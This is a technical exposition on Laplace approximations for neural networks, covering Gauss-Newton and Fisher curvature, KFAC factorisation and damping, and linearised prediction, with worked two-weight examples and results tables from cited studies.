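A network with two weights in sequence, $f=w_1w_2x$, shows what the residual term does. At $w_1=w_2=1$, with $\sigma^2=1$ and one example $x=1$, $y=0$, the data part of the Hessian is

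$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+1\cdot\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessian has eigenvalues 3 and −1, while the GGN has 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other, which leaves the product unchanged to first order. If we add a second example with the same input and a target of 2, its residual is −1, so the two residual terms cancel and the GGN equals the Hessian, even though the network fits neither example.

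Dropping the residual term is therefore safe if the residuals are small or average out. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, bound the error by the size of the residuals, so it is zero when the model fits the data perfectly. In classification, however, the error may not shrink relative to the GGN. In a two-class problem where the network gives the correct label probability $p$, the residual has size $1-p$ and the loss has curvature $p(1-p)$, and both go to zero at the same rate as the network becomes more confident. Unless its Jacobians are large, a very confident network also gets little curvature from its training data, so its approximate posterior stays close to the prior.

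### The Fisher matrix and its near namesake

Many papers on the Laplace approximation use the Fisher information matrix instead of the GGN. Its definition is

$$F=\sum_n\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x_n,\theta)}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log p(y\mid x_n,\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(y\mid x_n,\theta)^\top\Big],$$

where the labels $y$ are random draws from the network's own predictive distribution. For a softmax, each gradient is $J_n^\top(e_y-p)$. The covariance of $e_y$ over such draws is $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$, which is $\Lambda_n$, and so $F$ equals the GGN. The same holds for squared error with fixed noise. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (2017) derives the equality for any exponential-family likelihood whose natural parameters are the network's outputs. For a classifier this means linearising the network only up to the logits and counting the softmax as part of the loss.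 The Fisher is also the Hessian averaged over labels drawn from the model, because residuals have mean zero under those labels.

The "empirical Fisher" replaces the random labels with the training labels. Kunstner and colleagues stress that, despite its name, it is not a sampling estimate of the Fisher, since the training labels do not come from the model's distribution. Suppose a two-class network gives one class a probability of 99%. The Fisher weights the squared gradient of the logit by $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$. The empirical Fisher weights it by $0.01^2=0.0001$ if the prediction is right and $0.99^2=0.98$ if it is wrong. If one such prediction in a hundred is wrong, the average empirical weight is also 0.0099. But large networks often classify every training example correctly, and then the empirical Fisher in this example is 99 times too small. Where the data outweigh the prior, standard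 deviations in weight space are then up to ten times too wide.

Defenders of the empirical Fisher point out that it satisfies the formal definition of a GGN, which splits the loss into an outer and an inner function and ignores the second derivatives of the inner one. If the inner function is the probability of the correct label and the outer one is $-\log$, the result is the empirical Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues accept the algebra but show that the matrix from this split isn't guaranteed to approximate the Hessian, because the inner function now contains most of the curvature. They also found that some papers use the name "the Fisher" for the empirical Fisher, and that third parties had reimplemented published algorithms with the empirical Fisher. The name a paper gives its curvature matrix therefore doesn't always identify the matrix its code computes.

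A correct estimate of the Fisher matrix takes little extra computation. In *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, Martens and Grosse (2015) sampled a label from the network's prediction for each input and ran backpropagation using that label as the target. One additional pass of this kind gave estimates good enough for training.

### Blocks, diagonals and low rank

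The GGN of a large network has no curvature in most directions. Each training example contributes at most $C-1$ independent directions for a softmax with $C$ classes, so CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and ten classes, can constrain at most 450,000 directions. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so at least 95% of its directions have no curvature from the data. This motivates a low-rank approximation, which stores the $k$ directions with the highest curvature and uses only the prior for the rest. It requires storing $kP$ numbers for $P$ weights, and finding those directions for a whole network requires specialised algorithms.

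A block-diagonal form keeps one block per layer and sets the curvature between layers to zero. For a chain of $L$ weights, one per layer, all equal to 1, and $N$ examples with input 1 and unit noise, the full GGN gives an output variance of $L/(NL+\alpha)$, while the block-diagonal form gives $L/(N+\alpha)$. With ten layers, 100 examples and $\alpha=1$, the variances are 0.010 and 0.099. The block-diagonal variance is larger because it counts the same uncertainty once for every layer. The block-diagonal form also makes the posterior too narrow along directions in which the layers compensate for one another, where the full GGN leaves the variance at its prior value. The chain is an extreme case, but layers in real networks can also compensate for one another. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights leaves the output unchanged.

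Miani's (2026) central criticism of low-compute posteriors, in the thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, is that diagonal and layer-wise factored matrices obscure a split in weight space. An exact treatment of the linearised network separates directions that change the function on the training data from directions that do not.

Martens and Grosse offer some evidence that dropping the terms between layers is tolerable. In a small digit classifier with four hidden layers of 20 units each, the Fisher matrix was far from block-diagonal, but its inverse was much closer, and inverting the blocks separately approximated that inverse reasonably well. The inverse is the relevant matrix here because the Laplace covariance is an inverse. However, they examined only one small network, and they added a regularising term before inverting.

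The diagonal form treats all weights as independent, which was inadequate for MacKay's robot arm problem. Kronecker factorisation is an intermediate option within a single layer.

### Deriving the Kronecker factors

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), which Martens and Grosse developed to speed up training, compresses each layer's block by using the structure of the gradients that backpropagation computes. A fully connected layer $h=Wa$ has $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, where $a$ includes a constant 1 to account for biases. If $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $h$, then the derivative with respect to the weight $W_{ij}$ is $g_ia_j$, so the gradient for one example is the outer product $ga^\top$.

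Stacking the columns of this matrix into a vector gives $a\otimes g$. The symbol denotes the Kronecker product, which replaces every entry of the left factor by that entry times the whole right factor. By the rules for this product,

$$(a\otimes g)(a\otimes g)^\top=aa^\top\otimes gg^\top .$$

The layer's block of the Fisher is the average of this expression over training inputs and sampled labels, multiplied by the number of examples. KFAC replaces the average of the product with the product of the averages:

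$$N\,\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\otimes gg^\top\big]\;\approx\;N\,\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[gg^\top\big]=N\,A\otimes G .$$

For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the full block has $10^{12}$ entries and takes up 4 terabytes at four bytes each. $A$ and $G$ have a million entries each and take up 8 megabytes together. Because $(A\otimes G)^{-1}=A^{-1}\otimes G^{-1}$, inverting the product requires only two inversions of 1,000 by 1,000 matrices. Each takes on the order of $10^9$ operations, compared with $10^{18}$ for the full block. For $A\otimes G$, the log determinant in the evidence formula also splits into $m\log\det A+n\log\det G$. *S2O* (2026), a method for making networks robust to adversarial inputs, still uses the factored form because a full block for a layer of width $h$ would have on the order of $h^4$ entries.

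For every pair of weights, the approximation requires

$$\mathbb{E}[a_ja_l\,g_ig_k]=\mathbb{E}[a_ja_l]\,\mathbb{E}[g_ig_k],$$

which holds if products of the layer's inputs are statistically independent of products of its backpropagated signals. Martens and Grosse called this a major approximation, and expected that no realistic assumptions would make it exact. They showed that the error would vanish if inputs and signals were jointly Gaussian, though they knew of no reason why they should be.

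KFAC is exact for a data set with a single example, as *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) notes. It is also exact for the last layer of a regression network with fixed noise, where $\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$ is the same for every input. In other cases it can overestimate or underestimate the curvature. Suppose a weight's input has $a^2=4$ on half the examples and 0 on the rest, and $g^2$ is also 4 on half the examples and 0 on the rest. Both averages are 2, so KFAC gives a curvature of 4 per example. The true curvature is 8 if the large values always coincide, and 0 if they never do, because the weight then has no effect on the loss.

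KFAC captures correlations between weights, which the diagonal form ignores, but it represents the individual variances less accurately. For a 1,000 by 1,000 layer, a diagonal matrix has a million free entries, while the Kronecker product of two diagonal matrices has only about 2,000. *Stochastic Neural Network with Kronecker Flow* (2019) describes this as a form of parameter sharing that can severely restrict the covariance.

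### A Gaussian over weight matrices

Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks*, turned these factors into a posterior. A Gaussian whose covariance is a Kronecker product is a matrix normal distribution, which has one covariance matrix $U$ for the rows of $W$ and another, $V$, for its columns:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(W_{ij},W_{kl})=U_{ik}V_{jl}.$$

The weights into every unit of the layer thus have the same pattern of correlations, up to a scale factor. To sample a weight matrix, fill a matrix $E$ of the same shape with independent standard normal numbers and compute

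$$W=W_*+U^{1/2}E\,(V^{1/2})^\top,$$

where $W_*$ contains the trained weights and the square roots are, for example, Cholesky factors. The largest matrices in this computation are the size of the layer or of its two factors.

The prior complicates matters. The layer's precision matrix should be $N\,A\otimes G+\alpha I$, and this sum is generally not a Kronecker product, so we cannot invert the factors separately. An exact solution uses eigenvalues. Let $A$ have eigenvalues $a_i$ and eigenvectors $Q_A$, and let $G$ have eigenvalues $b_j$ and eigenvectors $Q_G$. The products of these eigenvectors are the eigenvectors of $A\otimes G$, and adding $\alpha I$ does not rotate them. The posterior variance along the direction $(i,j)$ is simply

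$$\frac{1}{N a_ib_j+\alpha}.$$

To sample, we multiply each entry of $E$ by the corresponding standard deviation and rotate the result with $Q_G$ and $Q_A$. This requires two eigendecompositions per layer, but they do not depend on $\alpha$, so trying another prior precision takes almost no extra work.

Ritter and colleagues chose damping instead, which adds part of the prior to each factor and so keeps the matrix normal form:

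$$\big(\sqrt N A+\sqrt\alpha\,I\big)\otimes\big(\sqrt N G+\sqrt\alpha\,I\big).$$

Along the direction $(i,j)$, the damped posterior has precision $Na_ib_j+\alpha+\sqrt{N\alpha}\,(a_i+b_j)$. The last term is an error introduced by damping. It is never negative, so it makes the posterior too narrow. The error is worst where one eigenvalue is large and the other is zero. With $N=10{,}000$, $\alpha=1$, $a_i=1$ and $b_j=0$, the data do not constrain the direction and the precision should be 1. Damping raises it to 101, which shrinks the standard deviation about tenfold. Such directions are common. If each factor has 1,000 eigenvalues and 100 of them are above zero, then 180,000 of the layer's million directions have exactly one zero eigenvalue, and only 10,000 have none.

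*A Framework for Strategic Discovery of Credible Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2024) criticises damping for this artificial concentration. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) keeps the exact sum and reports that networks sampled from the posterior need the extra concentration to avoid underfitting. Damping comes from training, where Martens and Grosse found that it often worked better than the exact sum, for reasons they described as "still somewhat mysterious".

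They also split the damping unevenly, adding $\pi\sqrt\alpha$ to one factor and $\sqrt\alpha/\pi$ to the other. By one measure, the best $\pi$ for limiting the unwanted term is the square root of the ratio of $A$'s average eigenvalue to $G$'s. If the averages are 100 and 0.01, this gives $\pi=100$ and reduces the average unwanted term from about $100\sqrt{N\alpha}$ to $2\sqrt{N\alpha}$. Published formulas differ in other ways too, so the same prior precision may mean different things in different papers. For example, Kristiadi and colleagues add $\alpha$ itself to each factor, so the prior contributes $\alpha^2$ to the product.

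### Correcting the eigenvalues

KFAC's eigenvectors may be useful even where its eigenvalues are wrong. Write $q_i$ for an eigenvector of $A$ and $u_j$ for one of $G$. The true curvature per example along their joint direction is

$$s_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[(q_i^\top a)^2(u_j^\top g)^2\big],$$

whereas KFAC uses $a_ib_j=\mathbb{E}[(q_i^\top a)^2]\,\mathbb{E}[(u_j^\top g)^2]$. Eigenvalue correction, which George and colleagues introduced for training in 2018, makes another pass over the data to measure $s_{ij}$ directly. The resulting matrix is never further from the true block than KFAC's, if we measure distance by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries.

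Lee, Humt and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Model Uncertainty of Neural Networks in Sparse Information Form*, applied the correction to the Laplace approximation. They compared the results on nine regression data sets with exact blocks, which they could compute because the networks were small. The normalised error on off-diagonal entries was 0.59–0.78 for KFAC and 0.47–0.54 after the correction. But the correction increased the error on the diagonal for eight of the nine data sets, including a rise from 0.08 to 0.26 on one about robot-arm kinematics. Backpropagation can provide the exact diagonal, so they added a diagonal matrix that restores it. They then discarded most of the eigenvectors to save memory.

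The table lists how many numbers each form stores. The figures for ResNet-50 come from Lee and colleagues, except for the full matrix.

| Form | 1,000 × 1,000 layer | ResNet-50 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $10^{12}$ | about $6\times10^{14}$ | nothing in the GGN |
| KFAC | 2 million | 154 million | links between layers; dependence between inputs and signals |
| Eigenvalue-corrected KFAC | 3 million | 179 million | links between layers; errors in the eigenvectors remain |
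| Low rank plus exact diagonal | depends on rank | 28 million | links between layers; most weak correlations |
| Diagonal | 1 million | 26 million | all correlations |

### Do the correlations improve predictions?

Ritter and colleagues compared their method with a diagonal Laplace approximation and with dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time and averages the results. They reported better uncertainty estimates on out-of-distribution inputs and more robustness to simple adversarial attacks. They also applied the method to a state-of-the-art convolutional network without retraining it. Sampling weights need not reduce accuracy much. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021), a ResNet-50 with weights drawn from a matrix normal posterior classified 75.9% of ImageNet validation images correctly, close to the original network's accuracy.

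Lee and colleagues tested the same three methods, along with ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. They deliberately trained overconfident networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They measured ECE on familiar test images and normalised entropy on unfamiliar ones, which were letters (notMNIST) for the MNIST networks and house numbers (SVHN) for the CIFAR-10 networks. Higher entropy means less confident predictions, which are better on unfamiliar images.

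| Method | ECE, MNIST | Entropy, notMNIST | ECE, CIFAR-10 | Entropy, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.395 | 0.06 | 0.082 | 0.25 |
| Dropout | 0.011 | 0.56 | – | – |
| Ensemble | 0.064 | 0.60 | 0.081 | 0.37 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 0.008 | 0.56 | 0.036 | 0.41 |
| KFAC Laplace | 0.008 | 0.60 | 0.035 | 0.41 |
| Eigenvalue-corrected | 0.012 | 0.62 | 0.034 | 0.42 |
| Lee and colleagues' form | 0.007 | 0.64 | 0.008 | 0.43 |

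The single network's ECE on MNIST is probably a misprint. The network classified 99.3% of the digits correctly, so overconfidence could contribute at most 0.007 to its ECE. Accuracy hardly differed between the methods. All the Laplace variants were much better calibrated than the single network on CIFAR-10, but KFAC barely differed from the diagonal form. The comparison with ensembles is not quite fair, because each Laplace variant's figures are the best of 300 hyperparameter settings.

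Results on ImageNet were similar. Lee and colleagues tried 100 random settings for each Laplace variant on five networks. Every variant was better calibrated than the ordinary network and than SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through. The diagonal form did about as well as the others, and a more accurate matrix did not lead to better uncertainty estimates. Lee and colleagues attributed this to tuning two hyperparameters, $\alpha$ and the number of data points $N$, as Ritter and colleagues had done. Tuning $N$ rescales the curvature, which can compensate for errors in its overall size. Lee and colleagues concluded that the diagonal form is a strong option in practice.

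Correlations made more difference in a setting that requires no sampling. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained one network on a series of tasks, using the posterior after each task as the prior for the next. The Gaussian becomes a quadratic penalty on changes to the weights, and its precision matrix $S_t$ grows with every task:

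$$S_{t+1}=S_t+\lambda H_{t+1},$$

where $H_{t+1}$ is the curvature of the new task's loss and $\lambda$ would be 1 if the approximation were perfect. Fifty versions of MNIST, each with the pixels in a different random order, served as tasks for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. With KFAC the average accuracy after all fifty stayed above 90%, close to that of a network trained on all the data at once, and well above the diagonal form. On a sequence of five image data sets ending with CIFAR-10, KFAC averaged 85.4% and the diagonal form 82.7%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10 itself, at 59.1% against 53.8%.

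The best $\lambda$ on the fifty tasks was 3, which suggests that even the KFAC posterior was too wide. Ritter and colleagues also tuned $\lambda$ for the diagonal form, so tuning cannot always make up for missing correlations. The outcomes may differ because the penalty depends mainly on directions with high curvature, whereas the variance of a prediction can depend more on flat directions, where the prior matters most and all the forms contain little information.

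### Attention layers and large models

The derivation of KFAC assumed that a layer uses its weights once per input. An attention layer, a main component of language models, applies the same matrices at every position in a text, and a convolution applies the same filter at every location in an image. With $T$ positions, the gradient for one example is a sum of outer products, $\sum_tg_ta_t^\top$, and its contribution to the Fisher has $T^2$ Kronecker terms:

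$$\sum_{s=1}^{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_sa_t^\top\otimes g_sg_t^\top .$$

When a layer shares its weights across positions, the Kronecker factorisation is no longer exact even for a single example. The curvature can be approximated by dropping the terms with $s\neq t$, which treats each position as a separate example, or by averaging the inputs over positions before forming the factors. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues, 2023) extended KFAC to networks with these layers.

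Memory becomes a problem again at this scale, because the factors grow with the square of a layer's width. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, a typical shape in language models, the two factors together have 285 million entries, over four times the number of weights. In the layer that scores each of 100,000 possible next tokens, the factor $G$ alone has $10^{10}$ entries and takes up 40 gigabytes.

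## Predicting with the linearised network instead of sampled networks

Sampling many sets of weights from the Gaussian posterior and averaging the resulting networks' outputs often gives much worse predictions than using the trained network alone. In *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, Immer, Korzepa and Bauer trained a convolutional network that classified 80.9% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. When they averaged over networks sampled from its KFAC posterior, accuracy fell to 21.7%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

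The failure was known before KFAC. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019) cites Neil Lawrence's 2001 doctoral thesis for it and also reports it on a regression problem with one input, where the error bars of the sampled networks filled the whole plot. *Linearised neural networks* (Allingham, Antoran and Fortuin, 2023) explains that much of the Gaussian's mass falls where the true posterior density is very low, and weights sampled from there produce wild functions.

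If the Gaussian were the true posterior, averaging over it would be the right way to predict under the model, so the poor predictions must come from some part of the approximation. The linearised Laplace approximation keeps the Gaussian but makes predictions with a linearised network.

### The output distribution

Expand the network to first order in the weights around the MAP estimate:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_*)+J(x)\,(\theta-\theta_*),$$

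where $J(x)$ is the Jacobian at $x$, with one row per output and one column per weight. This function is linear in the weights but not in the input, since $f(x;\theta_*)$ and $J(x)$ both vary with $x$ in a complicated way.

Under the approximate posterior, $\theta-\theta_*$ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. Multiplying a Gaussian vector by a fixed matrix gives another Gaussian vector, and so

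$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)\sim\mathcal N\big(f(x;\theta_*),\;J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top\big).$$

With a single output, the covariance reduces to $g(x)^\top H^{-1}g(x)$, the formula MacKay gave in 1992. He justified it by assuming that the output is nearly linear over the width of the posterior.

The predictive mean is the output of the trained network, so in regression linearisation does not change the prediction and only adds an error bar. In classification the outputs are logits, which must still be passed through the softmax. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer draw logits from the Gaussian and average the resulting probabilities. For ten classes, each draw consists of ten numbers instead of millions of weights. Most of the computation goes into the Jacobian, which has $C\times P$ entries for $C$ outputs and $P$ weights.

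### A network with two weights

A tiny network shows why the two kinds of prediction differ. Let $f(x)=c\,a\,x$, with weights $a$ and $c$, and fit it to the points $(1,\,1.2)$ and $(2,\,2.4)$ with unit noise variance and a prior precision of 1. The training objective is

$$\mathcal L=\tfrac52(1.2-ac)^2+\tfrac12(a^2+c^2),$$

and it has a minimum at $a=c=1$. The trained slope is thus 1, a little below the 1.2 that would fit the data perfectly. The Jacobian at $x$ is $(cx,\,ax)=(x,\,x)$. Summing over the two points and adding the prior gives the GGN precision, and including the residual term gives the true Hessian:

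$$\text{GGN}=\begin{pmatrix}6&5\\5&6\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{Hessian}=\begin{pmatrix}6&4\\4&6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The GGN has eigenvalue 11 along $(1,1)$, where both weights grow together, and eigenvalue 1 along $(1,-1)$, where one grows and the other shrinks. The second eigenvalue comes entirely from the prior and gives a posterior standard deviation of 1 in that direction. But moving one standard deviation along $(1,-1)$ takes the weights to $a=1.71$ and $c=0.29$, which lowers the network's slope from 1 to 0.5. The weights that keep the slope at 1 lie on the curve $ac=1$, which bends away from the straight line that the Gaussian follows.

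To get the average, write the weights as $a=1+u$ and $c=1+v$. The slope is

$$ac=1+u+v+uv .$$

The terms $u$ and $v$ average to zero, while $uv$ averages to the covariance of the two weights. Inverting the GGN gives a covariance of $-5/11$, so the sampled networks have a mean slope of 0.545. Using the Hessian instead gives a covariance of $-0.2$ and a mean slope of 0.8. The linearised network leaves out $uv$, so its mean slope stays at 1. These slopes can be compared with the mean slope under the true posterior, computed by numerical integration.

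| Prediction | Mean slope | Standard deviation | Chance of a negative slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| True posterior | 0.89 | 0.47 | 2% |
| Sampled networks, GGN | 0.55 | 0.83 | 18% |
| Sampled networks, Hessian | 0.80 | 0.57 | 7% |
| Linearised network, GGN | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1% |

At $x=3$ the linearised network predicts a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{9\times2/11}=1.28$. The true posterior gives a mean of 2.66 and a standard deviation of 1.40, while sampling from the GGN posterior gives a mean of 1.64 and a standard deviation of 2.48. The linearised standard deviation is slightly too small, but it is much closer to the true value than the sampled one.

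More data do not improve the sampled networks' predictions. If we repeat each observation 100 times, the trained slope rises to 1.198 and the true posterior concentrates around 1.2, but the sampled networks' slopes still average only 0.70 with the GGN. Even 200 such observations cannot determine how the slope divides between $a$ and $c$, so the variance along $(1,-1)$ stays at its prior value.

For any smooth network with one output, a second-order expansion gives the average over sampled networks as approximately

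$$f(x;\theta_*)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2_\theta f(x;\theta_*)\,\Sigma\big).$$

The trace sums the network's curvature over all directions in weight space, weighted by the posterior variance. In a large network, the data add no curvature to the GGN in most directions, so the GGN posterior keeps the full prior variance there. This does no harm if the output is constant along such a direction. But if the output is flat only to first order, as in the two-weight network, sampled networks differ from the trained one. When the sampled weights are far from the trained weights, the expansion is no longer accurate and the outputs can be almost anything.

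### The Gauss-Newton matrix as the curvature of a different model

MacKay's justification for linearising holds only if the posterior is narrow, but the posterior of a large network is very wide in most directions. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer gave a different justification. The GGN is the exact Hessian for any model that is linear in its weights, including $f_{\text{lin}}$, which has the same outputs and Jacobian as the network at $\theta_*$. Using the GGN therefore amounts to inferring the weights of the linearised model, so that model should also be used for prediction. Sampling instead draws weights from the linearised model's posterior and uses them in the original network.

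For example, the two-weight network has the linearisation $f_{\text{lin}}(x)=x\,(a+c-1)$. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior of this linear model is exactly Gaussian, with mean $(1,1)$ and the GGN as its precision. No Laplace approximation is necessary, so all of the error comes from replacing the network with its tangent. Antorán Cabiscol describes the thesis as taking the same view, treating the error bars of a pre-trained network as those of its "tangent linear model".

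Khan, Abedi and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes*, had already proved a version of this. They construct artificial targets

$$\tilde y_n=J_n\theta_*-\Lambda_n^{-1}r_n ,$$

where $r_n$ and $\Lambda_n$ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Their theorem states that the Laplace posterior with the GGN is the exact posterior of the linear model $\tilde y=J(x)\theta+\text{noise}$, with noise covariance $\Lambda_n^{-1}$ and the original prior. In the two-weight network the artificial targets are 2.2 and 4.4, and the linear model is $\tilde y=x(a+c)+\text{noise}$.

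A linear model with Gaussian weights is also a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its covariance function, or kernel, is

$$k(x,x')=\tfrac1\alpha J(x)J(x')^\top .$$

Apart from the factor $1/\alpha$, this is the neural tangent kernel, which other researchers had introduced to describe how very wide networks train. Khan and colleagues' result holds for networks of any width. It also gives a second way to compute the same error bars, using a matrix whose size depends on the number of training examples instead of the number of weights.

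For classification, the linearised model is a generalised linear model, which passes a linear function of the weights through a softmax, and its posterior is no longer exactly Gaussian. Immer (2020), in *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks*, separated two steps for this wider class of likelihoods, which also includes Poisson models of counts. The GGN changes the model, and the Laplace approximation then fits a Gaussian to the new model's posterior. Other methods can replace the Laplace approximation in the second step. Training rarely stops exactly at a minimum, so one can also continue by optimising the linearised model, which is a convex problem. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer call this refinement, and they used it only on small networks because it requires repeated access to the Jacobians of the whole training set.

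The linearised network's predictions are consistent with a GGN posterior, but they may not resemble those of the original network's true posterior. A mismatch between models also cannot fully explain the underfitting, because the mean slope of the two-weight network still falls to 0.8 when sampling from the Hessian's posterior, which involves no change of model. The rest of the error comes from fitting a Gaussian, which has straight axes, to a curved posterior. Later work describes this problem with differential geometry.

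### A step function with an uncertain edge

Immer, Korzepa and Bauer illustrated the problem with another two-parameter model, this time for classification. The inputs are −6, −4, −2, 2, 4 and 6, with label 0 for the negative ones and 1 for the positive ones. The logit is

$$f(x)=5\tanh(wx+b),$$

and both parameters have standard normal priors. The data do not reveal where between −2 and 2 the label changes, so $w$ and $b$ are both uncertain. But the classes are clearly in increasing order. In 100,000 samples from the true posterior, obtained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (a slow but accurate sampling method), $w$ was practically always positive.

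A Gaussian centred on the best $w$ cannot reproduce this one-sided shape. The best value is about 0.41 and the GGN posterior's standard deviation is about 0.58, so about 24% of its samples have a negative $w$. Most of these classify the data backwards. At $x=3$, the sampled probabilities for class 1 cluster near 0 and 1, and their average is too close to one half.

The linearised model uses the same Gaussian but avoids most of the bad predictions. When $w$ is negative, the original function flips over, whereas the linearised function changes linearly with $w$, at the rate it has at the best fit. At large $x$, where the tanh is nearly flat, changing $w$ has almost no effect on the linearised function. At $x=3$, about 26% of the sampled networks favour the wrong class, compared with about 6% of the linearised ones.

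Immer, Korzepa and Bauer also tried the full-Hessian posterior and a damped posterior, both narrower than the GGN posterior. Networks sampled from all three underfitted, though those from the damped posterior did so least. The linearised prediction came closest to the true posterior's prediction, even though it used the GGN posterior, the widest of the three.

### Error bars between clusters of data

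The results so far show only that the linearised network fixes problems caused by sampling. Regression is a better test of whether its error bars are useful, because good error bars should widen wherever data are missing, including between clusters.

Foong and colleagues tested this on two separate clusters of points from a noisy sine wave, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units. They compared the linearised Laplace approximation with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and with mean-field variational inference, which fits a Gaussian with independent weights by optimisation. Mean-field variational inference gave error bars about as narrow in the gap between the clusters as in the clusters themselves. The other two methods gave error bars that were narrow at the data and wide in the gap.

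The independence assumption is to blame. To change the function in the gap without disturbing it at the data, several weights have to change together in a coordinated way, and independent weights cannot do that. Foong and colleagues proved this for a simple case, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, fixed input weights and independent output weights $W_i$. Its output variance is

$$\sum_i\operatorname{Var}[W_i]\,\phi(a_i(x))^2+\operatorname{Var}[b],$$

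where $\phi$ is the ReLU function, $a_i(x)$ is the input to unit $i$ and $b$ is the output bias. Each $a_i$ is an affine function of $x$, so each term is convex, and so is the sum. A convex function cannot have a bump between two low points. When they kept the input weights fixed but allowed the output weights to be correlated, the wider error bars in the gap appeared. The same formula describes a diagonal Laplace approximation of the last layer, so that cannot represent a gap either if the hidden units are ReLUs.

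Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They removed the data between 1.5 and 3 from a one-dimensional problem and trained a network with 32 sigmoid units. In the gap, their Gaussian process had wider error bars than sampled networks or a standard Gaussian process. But their sampled networks came from a diagonal Gaussian, so the comparison does not separate the effect of linearising from the effect of keeping the correlations between weights.

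Foong and colleagues then used nine regression data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection. Besides the standard random splits, they made "gap" splits. For each input variable they sorted the data by its value, trained on the outer two thirds and tested on the middle third. The table gives the NLL for networks with two hidden layers of 50 tanh units. (In regression the NLL can be negative, because a probability density can exceed 1.)

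| Data set | Standard: trained | Standard: sampled | Standard: linearised | Gap: trained | Gap: sampled | Gap: linearised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.80 | 2.82 | 2.40 | 2.91 | 3.01 | 2.75 |
| Concrete | 3.33 | 3.29 | 3.07 | 3.68 | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| Energy | 0.86 | 2.67 | 0.65 | 113.1 | 17.2 | 6.3 |
| Kin8nm | −1.24 | −1.26 | −1.29 | −1.13 | −1.20 | −1.22 |
| Naval | −5.72 | −3.80 | −6.29 | 219.6 | 52.0 | 20.8 |
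| Power | 2.81 | 3.23 | 2.79 | 2.90 | 3.36 | 2.90 |
| Protein | 2.83 | 2.79 | 2.79 | 3.08 | 3.11 | 3.13 |
| Wine | 0.99 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| Yacht | 2.22 | 3.63 | 0.92 | 2.27 | 3.61 | 1.45 |

On the standard splits, the linearised network beat the sampled networks on every data set except protein, where they tied. This is surprising at first, since linearisation adds a second approximation. On the gap splits, the differences were largest on energy and naval, where the trained network was extremely overconfident. On the other data sets, linearised Laplace and mean-field inference performed about equally well.

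Foong and colleagues concluded that linearised Laplace was the only method to do well on the standard splits and avoid catastrophic results on the gap splits. That is generous, because on naval its NLL was 27 higher on the gap split than on the standard split, so its error bars were still far too narrow. With one hidden layer, sampled networks did better than the linearised one on the naval gap split, with an NLL of −2.2 against 15.7. Very wide error bars can lower the NLL when the test data are unlike the training data.

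On the UCI data sets, Foong and colleagues used the Laplace approximation only with tanh units, because ReLU units had caused problems in the sine-wave experiment. A ReLU's derivative jumps where the unit switches on, which makes the Jacobian and therefore the error bar jump too.

### Small classification problems

Immer, Korzepa and Bauer extended the comparison to classification, using an artificial problem with two banana-shaped classes. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 tanh units on 265 points, or roughly ten weights per point. The average prediction of the sampled networks was uncertain everywhere, while the linearised network gave a sensible boundary and became less certain away from the data. Sampling did somewhat better with one hidden layer and failed completely with three, even with a diagonal posterior. This fits the explanation that sampling does badly because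 the network is nonlinear in its weights, since deeper networks multiply more weights together.

They also used eight UCI data sets, with the same two-layer architecture and ten random splits for each. The table gives the NLL. The refined version uses variational inference in the linearised model.

| Data set | Trained | Sampled | Linearised | Linearised, diagonal | Linearised, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
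| Australian credit | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Breast cancer | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Ionosphere | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Glass | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Vehicle | 0.420 | 0.885 | 0.428 | 0.618 | 0.402 |
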